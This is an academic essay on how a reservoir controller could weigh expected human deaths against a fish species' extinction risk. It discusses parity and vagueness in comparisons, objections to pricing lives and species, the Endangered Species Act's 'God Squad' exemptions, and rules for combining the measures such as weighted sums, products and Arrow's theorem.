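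The mussels in the series must also differ only in degree in each respect. If the last few were so similar to their relatives that they no longer counted as separate species, losing them would be a different kind of loss, and the premise would not apply.

Other critics think the argument works only because the word "comparable" is vague. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap, yet removing enough grains does. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's small steps rely on the same kind of vagueness. Chang had replied in advance that comparability does not come in degrees, so "comparable" may not be vague, but she admitted that this might not be decisive.

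Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, also raised the concern that the premise may already assume that everything in the series is comparable, since any difference can be broken down into small differences in single respects. Chang answers that the premise applies only to a limited set of cases. This avoids the circularity but leaves open whether comparisons between lives and species are among those cases.

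*On the Possibility of Parity* (2026) proposes representing each item as a vector, a list with one number for each respect in which items are compared. Two items are on a par when each is better than the other in some respect. This definition is too broad. It would put P on a par with the policy that kills 3,000 people, because P kills fewer people and the other policy has a lower extinction risk.

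### Is "better" vague?

The philosopher John Broome thinks that "better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the matter. Broome thinks borderline cases of "better" account for hard comparisons, without any new relation beyond "better", "worse" and "equally good". He defends this view in a chapter of *Value Incommensurability* (2022), edited by Andersson and Herlitz.

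Broome uses a theory of vagueness on which a vague word has many acceptable precise meanings, called sharpenings. A statement is definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening. Suppose each sharpening of "better" corresponds to a value of *k* between 100 and 2,000. P is better than F when *k* is below 200 and worse when *k* is above 200, so neither policy is definitely better. P+ is definitely better than P but not definitely better than F, because P+ and F tie when *k* is 210.

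This matches people's hesitation about the three policies, but no sharpening makes all the premises of the small-improvement argument true. Premise 1 is false on every sharpening except 200, where premise 3 is false. On this account, people who accept both premises mistake "not definitely better" for "definitely not better".

Broome once had a more ambitious argument, that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability or parity. It is easiest to follow with the line of policies that each cause one expected death. Suppose, as a defender of parity or incomparability might, that they compare with F like this:

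| Extinction risk | Compared with F |
|---|---|
| 2% to 2.1% | Definitely better |
| 2.1% to 2.6% | Unclear whether it is better, but definitely not worse |
| 2.6% to 3.4% | Definitely not better, worse or equal |
| 3.4% to 4% | Unclear whether it is worse, but definitely not better |
| Above 4% | Definitely worse |

The policy with a 2.3% risk may or may not be better than F, but F is definitely not better than it. Broome found it odd that a policy with this advantage over F should not simply be better. He proposed the collapsing principle: if Y is definitely not better than X, but it is not definite that X is not better than Y, then X is definitely better than Y. The principle makes the 2.3% policy definitely better than F, which contradicts the second row. The same reasoning rules out the fourth row. The middle row could be right only if its boundaries were perfectly sharp, so Broome concluded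 that the whole region between definitely better and definitely worse is vague.

*Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004) called the collapsing principle dubious, and Elson constructed a counterexample in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*. Suppose he prefers to spend his holidays in large countries and doesn't otherwise care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better for him than France, but France may be better than Ireland. The collapsing principle then implies that France is definitely better. Since only largeness could make it better, France must be definitely large, which contradicts the assumption that it is borderline.

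Broome now accepts that the principle is not always true, though he thinks it may hold in ordinary cases. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, showed how a formal model can include both vagueness and options that are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to each other. The collapsing argument therefore doesn't rule out parity or incomparability.

The vagueness view also explains why the case for preferring F seems to get steadily stronger as the extinction risk rises from 2.1% to 4%, since F is better on more and more sharpenings. In the table's middle row, by contrast, every policy compares with F in the same way. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl also argue for the view from language. They claim that with comparative words such as "taller" and "better", one of any two things is always at least as tall or as good as the other. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability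 and the repugnant conclusion*, answer with an imaginary society in which people rank above their own descendants and nobody else. Two cousins there would be neither higher, lower nor equal in rank, and this would not be due to vagueness.

Chang objects that people can settle a borderline case of baldness by deciding how to use the word, but can't settle a hard choice that way. If an official declared that "better" would now mean better at *k* = 250, the people in the valley could still ask whether the fish is worth two more deaths. Defenders of vagueness may say that people would keep asking only because so much is at stake. In her chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Chang replies that the question also stays open when little is at stake, as when a teacher has to decide which of two children's finger paintings is more beautiful. Her objection is a good one against treating the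 choice of *k* as a matter of wording, but it is weaker if choosing a sharpening means deciding, with reasons, how much each harm should count.

### Several permissible rankings

Wlodek Rabinowicz holds that one option is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it, and that two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one.

Hájek and Rabinowicz develop this into a model of all the permissible preference orderings, meaning complete rankings that a person could reasonably hold. A is better than B if every permissible ordering ranks A higher, and equally good if every ordering ranks them equally. When the orderings disagree, Hájek and Rabinowicz call the options "incommensurable". If each value of *k* from 100 to 2,000 gives a permissible ordering, all of them rank P+ above P but they disagree about how either compares with F, which is the pattern that the small-improvement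 argument describes.

The model is attractive mainly because it explains why the pattern occurs. People can reasonably give different weights to lives and species, so there is no fixed exchange rate between them. The model also allows for degrees of betterness. Suppose there are ten permissible orderings, with *k* at 150, 250, 350 and so on up to 1,050. Nine of them rank F above P, so F is "almost better" than P.

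But the share depends on which orderings are listed. With values of 125, 250, 500 and 1,000, only three in four orderings would favour F. Hájek and Rabinowicz let some orderings count for more than others, but they choose the weights to fit value judgments they already accept. The resulting share can describe those judgments but is poor independent evidence for them.

A series of changes that are almost improvements can also end in something worse. Imagine four policies, A to D, each of which saves a few more lives than the last and takes more water from a wild river. Three permissible orderings agree that at some point the river stops being wild, and that the extra lives saved don't make up for this. They disagree about where the point is:

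| Where the river stops being wild | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Between C and D | C, B, A, D |
| Between B and C | B, A, D, C |
| Between A and B | A, D, C, B |

Two of the three orderings rank B above A, two rank C above B, and two rank D above C, but all three rank A above D. With more policies and more orderings, the majority at each step can be as large as one likes. A manager who approved each change because nearly every reasonable view favored it could end up with a policy that every reasonable view ranks below the original one.

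Hájek and Rabinowicz introduced degrees of incommensurability to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim in population ethics that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, call the proposal a step forward but argue that it avoids that conclusion only with serious drawbacks.

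Hedden, in *Transitivity, Majority Rule, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, doubts that the model must be about permissible preferences. The mathematics stays the same if we replace "permissible orderings" with "sharpenings of *better*". He also points out that "biodiverse" works similarly. One ecosystem may have a couple more species while another has slightly more genetic variety. Neither seems more biodiverse, and adding one species to either wouldn't change that. Nobody would explain this by saying that it is permissible to prefer either ecosystem. If one explanation should cover both "better" and "biodiverse", vagueness is the simpler choice.

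The remaining disagreement is about what "may" means. On the permissible-orderings view, someone who sets *k* at 150 and someone who sets it at 1,000 can both be right in their preferences, whereas on the vagueness view it is unsettled which of them is right.

### Two decisions in a row

The views differ most in practice when someone makes more than one choice. Broome tests them on the case of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French Forces. The reservoir case is similar. In January, the dam's operator can choose P+ or F and chooses F. In February, before F has taken effect, P+ is no longer available but P still is, and the operator switches to P. The operator ends up with P after turning down P+, which would have caused fewer deaths at the same risk to the fish.

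If one policy is better but people don't know which, at least one of these choices was a mistake. The operator should think harder about how much weight each harm deserves. If a decision can't wait, the operator should act on a best guess and not change it without a reason.

If the policies are incomparable, Raz would let the operator pick either one, since there are good reasons for both. The economist Amartya Sen likewise requires only that the chosen option be no worse than any alternative. Both of the operator's choices are then permissible, although together they give a worse result than keeping P+. Chang, however, thinks a choice between incomparable options can't be justified at all.

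If the policies are on a par, Chang says the operator may commit to one of them. Someone who commits to a career gains a new reason to pursue it, which can make it the better choice from then on. An operator who committed in January to protecting the fish might therefore have had good reason to keep F in February. Chang also allows people to "drift" into an option without committing to it, and thinks they may later change direction even if they lose something by doing so. This is plausible when the person who chooses a career also bears the loss from changing it, but much less plausible for the dam, where the people who might die have made no such commitment.

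If "better" is vague, the operator has definitely done something wrong. Choosing F over P+ was wrong on every sharpening that sets *k* below 210, and choosing P over F was wrong on every sharpening that sets it above 200, so at least one choice was wrong whatever the value of *k*. There may be no answer to which choice was the mistake, just as there may be no answer to which hair made the difference between bald and not bald. The operator can avoid this by sharpening "better" to a single value of *k* and using it for both decisions.

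The permissible-orderings view leads to similar advice. No permissible ordering ranks P above F and F above P+, because it would then have to rank P above P+. The operator may follow any permissible ordering but should use the same one for both decisions. Broome objects that people can reasonably change their minds between decisions, so the view doesn't show that the operator did anything wrong. The theory alone doesn't provide rules for choosing when several sets of weights are defensible.

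The harm from inconsistency adds up even if no value of *k* is correct. If operators at ten such dams each turned down P+ and ended up with P, they would cause one more expected death in total without making any fish safer.

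## Objections to putting prices on lives and species

Someone can rank two things and still think it wrong to put a price on either. A woman may know that her oldest friendship matters more to her than a new car, and still be insulted if a stranger asks what she would charge to end it. Similarly, people who agree on whether policy F or policy P is better may still object to reaching that conclusion by pricing the valley's residents and the fish.

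In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that being a friend involves refusing to trade the friend for money, and he took a similar view of refusing money to leave a spouse for a month. Such refusals don't mean that the relationship outweighs everything else. People who would be indignant at the offer may still accept a job that takes them away from their spouse for just as long, because they are willing to bear the separation for a good reason but not to sell their time together.

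Elizabeth Anderson applies a similar idea to public policy in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She argues that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. For example, they use a hammer, respect a colleague, love a child and feel awe at a mountain. A commodity is something people can properly value just for its use and trade freely. In the chapter *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Safety, and Environmental Quality*, she argues that human life and the environment are not mere commodities, and that cost-benefit analysis overlooks their proper roles in public life by treating them as if they were.

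Anderson's view casts doubt on whether wage studies measure what workers think safety is worth. A roofer with three children, for example, may take a dangerous job out of a duty to support them, and the extra pay then partly reflects that duty.

Setting *k*, the number of deaths per extinction, without using dollars would not fully answer her objection, since lives and species would still be measured on the same scale. Her argument is stronger against some trades than others. A dam owner who raises the flood risk to sell more electricity treats the residents' safety as a business expense. But an operator who has to choose between P and F may respect both the residents and the fish.

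### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff thinks that cost-benefit analysis confuses what people want as consumers with what they judge to be right as citizens. He asked his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few had visited the valley or expected to while it stayed wild. Many liked the idea of skiing there, but almost all thought the resort was wrong.

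An economist could include the students' opposition in the analysis by asking what they would pay to stop the resort. Sagoff calls this a category mistake, because it treats a judgment as a strong desire. A jury doesn't reach a verdict by adding up what each juror would pay for a conviction.

His distinction creates a problem for the surveys used to value the fish. They ask people to vote on a tax, and some respondents probably vote as citizens, for what they think the country should do. Multiplying their answers by 130 million households then adds up moral opinions as if they were personal losses. Still, citizens also have to consider a policy's harms and costs. Someone who thinks the country should save the fish may change their mind on learning that two more people would die. Shrader-Frechette, in *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis*, adds that economic methods can help environmental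 causes, for example by showing that nuclear power is not cost-effective.

Steven Kelman, a political scientist, argued in 1981 that pricing something can reduce its value. A society can show how much it values a thing by declaring that it is not for sale, but not once the thing has an official price. Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling attacked pricing more broadly in *Priceless* (2004). They ridiculed survey results such as the $6 that an average family would pay to protect the striped shiner, and wrote that a precise price for nature "contains no useful information". They pointed out that countries banned whaling because of a widely shared ethical judgment, not a cost-benefit analysis.

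### Taboo trade-offs

Psychologists have studied how people react to such prices. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca (1997) used the term "protected values" for values that people say they won't trade for anything, especially money. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) distinguished a taboo trade-off, which sets something sacred against something ordinary such as money, from a tragic trade-off between two sacred things.

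In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator deciding whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old boy who needed a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the administrator could instead spend the $1 million the transplant would cost on other hospital needs. In the tragic version, he could instead give the only available liver to another sick boy. The researchers also varied which option he chose, and whether he found the decision easy and made it quickly or found it hard and took a long time.

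Participants thought better of a decision-maker who deliberated at length over which of two boys to save, but they thought worse of him for deliberating at length between saving a boy and saving money, even if he ended up saving the boy.

Choosing between P and F looks like a tragic trade-off, since many people regard both human life and the survival of a species as sacred. Converting each into dollars makes it look like a taboo trade-off instead. Some of the anger at a figure such as $10.7 million per death may therefore come from the use of dollars, and people might react more calmly if a public body asked directly how many human deaths would be as bad as one extinction.

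Such reactions show what people find offensive, which is weak evidence of what is wrong. They are also less absolute than they sound. Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000) found that people who claimed to hold protected values often accepted trade-offs when the harm was small or unlikely, or after thinking of counterexamples. The controller deals mainly in small probabilities, so some people who say that no extinction is ever acceptable may accept a one-point rise in the risk of extinction.

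### People who refuse to name a price

Some survey respondents object to being asked to pay to protect a species. To identify them, researchers ask people who vote against a plan, such as a tax to protect fish from a dam, for their reasons. People who can't afford the tax or don't care about the fish have a true willingness to pay (WTP) below the stated price. But if someone answers that nobody should put a price on a species, or that the dam's owner should pay, researchers call this a protest answer, and it reveals little about how much that person cares about the fish.

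Analysts usually either drop the protest answers or count them as zero. Suppose 1,000 people take the fish survey, 200 of them protest, and the other 800 would pay an average of $20. The choice between the two methods decides which policy the controller follows:

| Treatment of protest answers | Average WTP | *k* | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | $20 | 243 | F |
| Counted as zero | $16 | 194 | P |

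Dropping the protesters assumes that on average they would pay as much as everyone else. Counting them as zero treats people who think the fish is beyond price the same as people who don't care if it dies out, so the fish's most committed defenders lower its estimated value. But some protesters may just dislike taxes and be using principle as an excuse.

Asking how much compensation people would accept (WTA) reverses the effect. A respondent who would refuse every sum on principle has no finite WTA, so the average isn't finite either. If the analyst enters $1 million for just one such person in 1,000, that entry would outweigh everyone else's answers, raising the average by $1,000 and *k* by about 12,000.

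The protesters are rejecting the scale itself, so no way of coding their answers captures what they mean. An honest analysis would report the results under both treatments, the share of people who protested, and their reasons. If the two results favour different policies, as they do here, the survey can't settle which policy to choose.

### When US law called species incalculable

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 requires US federal agencies to make sure their actions are not likely to jeopardise a listed species. The best-known test of that duty is the Supreme Court case *TVA v. Hill* (1978). The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, had nearly finished the Tellico Dam when biologists discovered the snail darter, a small fish that the reservoir threatened to wipe out. A lower court had found that abandoning the dam would waste some $53 million, though opponents disputed the figure.

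The Supreme Court ruled in favor of protecting the fish. The majority found that Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost" and had viewed the value of endangered species as "incalculable". It said that courts had no authority to make "such fine utilitarian calculations".

TVA v. Hill supports the objection to pricing less than it seems to. The word "incalculable" came from a House committee report, which mostly described species as resources with unknown uses, such as undiscovered cures for cancer. Such a value can be incalculable because nobody has enough information, even if there is nothing wrong with calculating it. The Court also stressed that setting priorities was up to Congress, and it refused to weigh the dam against the fish mostly for that reason.

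Later in 1978, Congress changed the priorities by creating the Endangered Species Committee, often called the "God Squad", which can exempt a project from the Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), the committee must usually find that there is no reasonable and prudent alternative, that the project's benefits outweigh those of other courses of action, and that the project matters regionally or nationally. An exemption normally comes with measures to limit the harm.

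The committee considered Tellico in 1979 and unanimously refused an exemption. One member, the economist Charles Schultze, observed that the dam's benefits would not even cover the cost of finishing it. Cost-benefit reasoning therefore supported protecting a fish whose value the Court had called incalculable. Congress then exempted the dam in a spending bill.

Before 2026, the committee had granted only two exemptions. One allowed a dam in Wyoming that affected whooping cranes, and the other allowed logging in northern spotted owl habitat in Oregon, though that request was later withdrawn (Brown, 2026, *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling*).

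On 31 March 2026, the committee unanimously exempted oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico from the Endangered Species Act in a meeting of about 15 minutes, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil, gas industry secures Endangered Species Act exemption in Gulf of Mexico*. Rice's whale lives only in the Gulf, and federal scientists estimated in 2022 that 51 were left. In 2025 they found that the oil and gas programme could jeopardise the species' survival without precautions such as measures to stop ships from hitting whales.

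The committee relied on a clause it had never used before, under which it "shall" grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds one necessary for national security. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf* reports that the committee believed the usual standards did not apply, so it did not have to find that the benefits of drilling outweighed those of any alternative. The Act had earlier protected species whatever the financial cost, and national security now overrode that protection, again without any weighing.

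The order keeps the existing precautions, but the Harvard programme finds it unclear how anyone could enforce them under the Act. Courts have yet to decide whether the exemption is lawful. Farah reports that a judge dismissed a challenge to the 2025 analysis because the exemption had made it moot (*Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*, 2026). On 23 November, another judge dismissed a suit against the exemption itself, ruling that such cases belong in the appeals courts. Related cases are before the Fifth Circuit (*Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction*, 2026).

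### Does every choice imply a price?

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, answered Ackerman and Heinzerling in *Your Money or Your Life*, published in The New Republic. He argues that a government puts an implicit value on deaths whenever it decides how far to reduce a risk, and should be honest about this. Suppose a strict limit on arsenic in drinking water would cost $900 million a year and prevent at most five deaths a year. A government that adopts the limit to prevent those deaths is spending at least $180 million per death avoided, and might save far more people by spending the money elsewhere.

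Ackerman and Heinzerling reply that there is no evidence that society is near the limit of what it can spend on health and the environment. Sunstein answers that spending more may be possible without being best. He adds that pricing can lead to more protection, since cost-benefit studies strongly supported removing lead from petrol.

He is right that every policy has consequences for both sides of a trade-off, but the people who chose it may not have had an exchange rate in mind. Suppose the dam's operator has promised a fishing community never to let the extinction risk exceed 2%, and so follows F. Choosing F over P implies that *k* is at least 200. If F led to five more deaths than P the next year and the operator kept the promise, *k* would have to be at least 500. The operator need not have come to value the fish more, because the promise was the reason for both choices.

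An operator who acted on a *k* of 300 would have switched to P in the second year. Changing the amounts at stake can therefore help show whether a price explains someone's choices. The Gulf exemption would be another poor source of prices. The Secretary of Defense acknowledged that drilling faced no halt at the time, and wanted to remove the threat of one. Dividing the value of the oil at risk by the added danger to the whales wouldn't show what the committee thought a whale species was worth.

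But a by-product can still matter a great deal. Whatever the operator's reasons, five more people would die because of the promise, and their families could fairly ask whether it was worth keeping. An implied price helps expose such harms, even though it is poor evidence of what anyone values.

The other common reply is that measuring something in money does not put it up for sale. Courts award money for wrongful deaths, for example, but paying it does not give anyone permission to kill. In *New Foundations of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2006), Matthew Adler and Eric Posner defend cost-benefit analysis as a practical way to estimate how policies affect people's overall wellbeing, not as a test of what is right.

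Ackerman and Heinzerling suspect that the distinction between measuring and selling does not hold in practice. They ask whether a company that has paid the official price for safety is then "pardoned for its sins" against the people it endangers. Agency officials can avoid this by reading the analysis and refusing a trade they find indecent, but software that acts on the total has no such step. If its objective includes electricity revenue and prices a death at $10.7 million, it will raise the flood risk whenever doing so earns more than $10.7 million per expected death. A builder who thinks that measuring is not selling has to write that distinction into the controller, for example by leaving revenue out of the objective or ranking safety strictly above it.

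### Is it wrong to leave the choice to a machine?

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that handing some high-stakes decisions to AI degrades human dignity even if the AI always decides correctly. A defendant facing life in prison, or a patient denied a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from someone who understands what it means for that person and takes responsibility for it. Susienka thinks AI can't do this, because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability. People who hand over such decisions also lose something, since they stop exercising their own moral judgment.

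The argument is strongest where someone already has a duty to a particular person, as a doctor has to a patient. Susienka sets these cases apart from self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, which often have to act too fast for a person to step in. A dam in a flood is more like a self-driving car. Its operator also doesn't know which of the 20,000 residents would die under F, so the operator can't consider any individual's circumstances. If the software prevented even one death that a human operator would not, most residents would probably want it to control the gates.

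Choosing *k*, by contrast, can take months. The choice sets how much danger people will accept on each other's behalf, which brings it close to the duties between citizens that Susienka also discusses. Residents could reasonably feel wronged if the fish's value of 200 of their lives had come out of a tuning run without anyone deciding on it.

Having an engineer approve each release would do little to fix this. Susienka doubts that human supervisors would often overrule a machine, and quotes Karen Yeung's warning that they may become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for systems they only partly control. An engineer on duty at 3 a.m. can check a faulty water gauge, but is in no position to reconsider what a species is worth. The people who set *k* should make that judgement before the flood and be named as responsible for it.

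## Rules for combining the measures

The value of *k*, the number of deaths that count as much as one extinction, determines the reservoir controller's choice only if the controller adds up the harms. It could instead multiply them, put limits on them, or protect people first and consider the fish second. These rules can lead to different choices even when everyone agrees on the figures for policies P, M and F.

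Any sensible rule should satisfy the Strong Pareto principle, though some popular rules do not. The principle, which Hedden and Muñoz defend in *Dimensions of Value*, holds that an option is better overall than any option it dominates.

### Adding the raw numbers

The simplest rule adds the two numbers for each policy and picks the lowest total. The result depends on how someone happened to write down the extinction risk:

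| Policy | Deaths + percentage points | Deaths + hundredths of a point |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 300 = 301 |
| M | 1.9 + 2.6 = 4.5 | 1.9 + 260 = 261.9 |
| F | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 200 = 203 |

P wins in the first column and F in the second, though nothing about the dam has changed. In the first column, one percentage point of risk counts as one death, so *k* is 100. In the second, a hundredth of a point counts as one death, so *k* is 10,000. A programmer who leaves out the weights to stay neutral still sets an exchange rate by choosing a unit.

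### Weighted sums and swing weights

A weighted sum avoids this problem if the weight has its own unit. If *k* is 300 deaths per extinction, that equals 3 deaths per percentage point of extinction risk, or 0.03 deaths per hundredth of a point, so the sum favors F whichever unit the programmer uses. In *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, Keeney (2002) calls such exchange rates value trade-offs.

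Many organisations set weights differently, by scoring each option from 0 to 10 on every measure and giving each measure a percentage for its importance. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* warns that the ranking then depends on the scoring scales, even when the weights stay the same. Suppose deaths and extinction risk each get 50%, and the death score runs from 10 for no deaths to 0 for ten deaths. If the extinction score runs from 10 at a 2% risk to 0 at 3%, F wins with 8.5 points to P's 4.5. If it runs from 10 at no risk to 0 at certain extinction, P wins with 9.35 to F's 8.4. A statement such as "people and nature matter equally" is therefore meaningless until someone specifies how many people are being weighed against how much nature.

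Swing weighting ties the weights to definite amounts. The analyst describes an imaginary policy with the worst value on each measure among the options, here 3 expected deaths and a 3% extinction risk. The operator then says which improvement matters more, cutting the deaths from 3 to 1 or cutting the risk from 3% to 2%. If the operator chooses the deaths, that swing scores 100, and the operator rates the other against it, say at 60. One percentage point of risk is then worth 60% of two deaths, or 1.2 deaths, so *k* is 120 and the controller follows P.

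If another policy had a 12% extinction risk, the second swing would run from 12% to 2%, ten times as large, so it should score 600. People who rate importance directly tend not to make this adjustment. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments in which people's importance weights did not respond to the range of outcomes. In 1992, Keeney had called this kind of error "the most common critical mistake".

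Swing weighting also has a drawback, which is that the operator must judge extreme policies that nobody would propose. With ten measures, the operator has to imagine a policy that is terrible on nine and excellent on one. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a study of how to respond to an invasive species, used a more general method that lets an expert compare outcomes closer to their experience. Each answer rules out some weights, and the expert can give a range instead of an exact figure. This usually leaves a set of acceptable weights, so the operator also needs a way to choose a policy using the whole set.

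### What adding takes for granted

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is the standard account of when it is legitimate to add up values for separate measures. The main condition is mutual preferential independence. It requires that the trade-offs within any group of measures stay the same whatever the levels of the other measures. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) states that an additive value function can represent someone's preferences if and only if this condition holds. (With only two measures the condition is too weak, and the theory uses a stricter one.)

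Suppose the builder adds a third measure, the number of other native fish species in the river. Someone might accept two more deaths to save the river's last native fish species, but not to save one of ten. That person's trade-off between deaths and extinction risk depends on the third measure, so no sum of three separate terms can describe their view. The builder can still group the measures that interact, value each group as a whole and add up those values.

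When outcomes are uncertain, a further condition is additive independence, which *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) defines as indifference between any two lotteries that give each measure, taken separately, the same chances. Suppose two policies each carry a 50% chance of a flood that kills 100 people and a 50% chance that the fish dies out. Under the first, either both disasters happen or neither does, while under the second exactly one happens. Additive independence requires the operator to be indifferent between the policies, but many people would prefer the second because it can't end in both disasters. *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) gives an example with health and wealth in which the condition fails.

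A weaker condition, mutual utility independence, allows one extra term. For two measures, the total harm is then

*d* + *ke* + *cde*

where *d* is the number of deaths, *e* is 1 if the fish dies out and 0 if it survives, and *c* is the extra harm per death when both happen. The reservoir table can't supply this term, because it gives the chance of extinction but not the chance that extinction and a deadly flood occur together. If the two are independent, leaving the term out probably does little damage. With a 1% chance of a flood and a 3% chance of extinction, both would happen 0.03% of the time. It could matter more if a single dam failure would cause both.

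### Why M never wins

M is Pareto-optimal, but no value of *k* makes it the best policy. Moving from P to M adds 0.9 deaths and lowers extinction risk by 0.4 percentage points, so M beats P only if 0.004*k* is greater than 0.9, which requires *k* to be above 225. Moving from M to F adds 1.1 deaths and lowers the risk by another 0.6 points, so M beats F only if *k* is below about 183.

People who like compromises may see this as a flaw in the rule, but mixing P and F can cause fewer expected deaths than M with the same expected extinctions. If ten identical dams each had their own endemic fish, following M at all ten would cause 19 expected deaths and 0.26 expected extinctions. Following P at six and F at four would cause 18 expected deaths and the same 0.26 expected extinctions. With a single dam, a random draw that picked P 60% of the time and F otherwise would give the same advantage in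 expectation.

M can win if each further death, and each further point of extinction risk, counts for more than the last. One way to model this is to square both the deaths and the risk in percentage points, multiply the squared risk by 1.5, and add the results. The totals are 14.5 for P, 13.75 for M and 15 for F. A builder who wants M should be able to justify the assumption that harm grows in this way by something other than a preference for the middle option.

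Someone who assumes that a machine minimises a weighted sum can also infer the weights from its behaviour. *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) does this for machines with undisclosed objectives. At the setting such a machine chooses, a slight change in either direction leaves the weighted total the same. If opening the dam's gates slightly further would add 0.03 expected deaths and reduce extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points, the controller's *k* must be 0.03 ÷ 0.0001 = 300.

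Bontempi imagines a self-driving car that learned to drive in the Arizona desert and drives the same way through central Naples. An Italian driver who accepts this implicitly gives less weight to human life than the car's designers did, because the same speed now endangers more people. The method gives wrong answers if the machine isn't minimising deaths plus *k* times the extinction risk. An auditor who saw the controller choose M over both P and F would know that it was following some other rule.

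### Multiplying instead of adding

A weighted product raises each measure to a power and multiplies the results:

deaths^*a* × risk^*b*

This rule chooses the option with the lowest product. When the exponents *a* and *b* are both 1 and risk is in percentage points, P scores 3, M scores 4.94 and F scores 6. If risk is in hundredths of a point, the scores are 300, 494 and 600. Changing the unit multiplies every score by the same number, so it can't change the ranking. The rule chooses P until *b* is about 2.7 times *a* and F after that, but never M.

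If all the numbers are positive, weighted products are the only rules that keep the same ranking when any of the units change, given two modest conditions. The ranking must be continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the numbers can't overturn a clear preference, and it must prefer an option that is better on every measure. Weymark and Tsui (1997) showed this result in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, for measures that have a true zero but an arbitrary unit, as mass does, and whose units can't be compared with each other.

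A policy with no expected deaths gets the lowest possible score, zero, even if it is certain to wipe out the fish. It therefore ties with a policy that causes no deaths and carries only a 1% extinction risk, which violates Strong Pareto. Weymark and Tsui proved that no rule meets all the requirements together with Strong Pareto when measures can be zero. If measures can also be negative, as a change in the trout's welfare could be, a single measure has to decide every case, even if Strong Pareto is dropped. Programmers sometimes add a small constant to avoid zeros, but this makes the result depend on units again, since adding 0.01 to a risk in percentage points is different from adding 0.01 to the same risk expressed as a probability between 0 and 1.

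A worse problem for the controller is that only percentage changes count. Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 3. F then wins with the lower score, 24 to P's 27. Now suppose the valley held a thousand times as many people, so that P caused 1,000 expected deaths and F 3,000. F would still win, even though it would cause 2,000 more expected deaths to reduce extinction risk by one percentage point. A weighted sum with a *k* of 300 also favours F in the original case, but favours P in the larger one.

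The product behaves this way because the theorem doesn't distinguish a real increase in deaths from the same deaths counted in a different unit. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) traces this concern to Amartya Sen and illustrates it with two people. Policy X gives them welfare levels of 40 and 70, and policy Y gives them 50 each. The rule chooses the policy with the larger total unless someone falls below a fixed minimum, in which case it favours the worst off. At first no one is below the minimum, so the rule chooses X.

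If everyone's welfare then really halves, someone falls below the minimum and Y wins. An analyst who also halves the unit of measurement gets the original numbers back, although people are still worse off and Y should still win. A rule that uses only the numbers must make the same choice between X and Y in this case as in the original one.

The reservoir case hardly needs a rule that works in any unit, because one death is a fixed unit and the other scale has a natural maximum at certain extinction. The builder only has to write down the units and convert *k* if they change.

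### When measures take the place of voters

A builder who can't agree on weights might let the measures vote, so that a policy beats another if it does better on most of them. In the reservoir example, each policy beats each of the others on one measure and loses on the other, so all three tie. With three measures and three different policies, the votes can go round in a circle:

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
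|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | X | Y | Z |
| Extinction risk | Y | Z | X |
| Lost electricity | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y on deaths and electricity, Y beats Z on deaths and extinction risk, and Z beats X on extinction risk and electricity, so each option loses to another on two measures. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for voters in 1785.

Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the difficulty goes far beyond majority voting. D’Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, restate his theorem with measures in place of voters. Suppose a rule knows only how each measure ranks the options, and has to produce a complete ranking without circles. With three or more options, no such rule can satisfy four further conditions:

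- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every measure ranks one option above another, so does the rule.
- Its ranking of two options depends only on how the measures rank those two.
- No single measure always gets its way.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026), which concerns tests that score AI models on several criteria, avoids Arrow's impossibility result by giving up the first condition. In 1966, Sen identified patterns of rankings that prevent circles under majority voting. For instance, an odd number of measures can't produce a circle if every set of three options includes one that no measure ranks last. A builder can check this for a fixed list of policies but can't rely on it for a controller that receives new forecasts every day.

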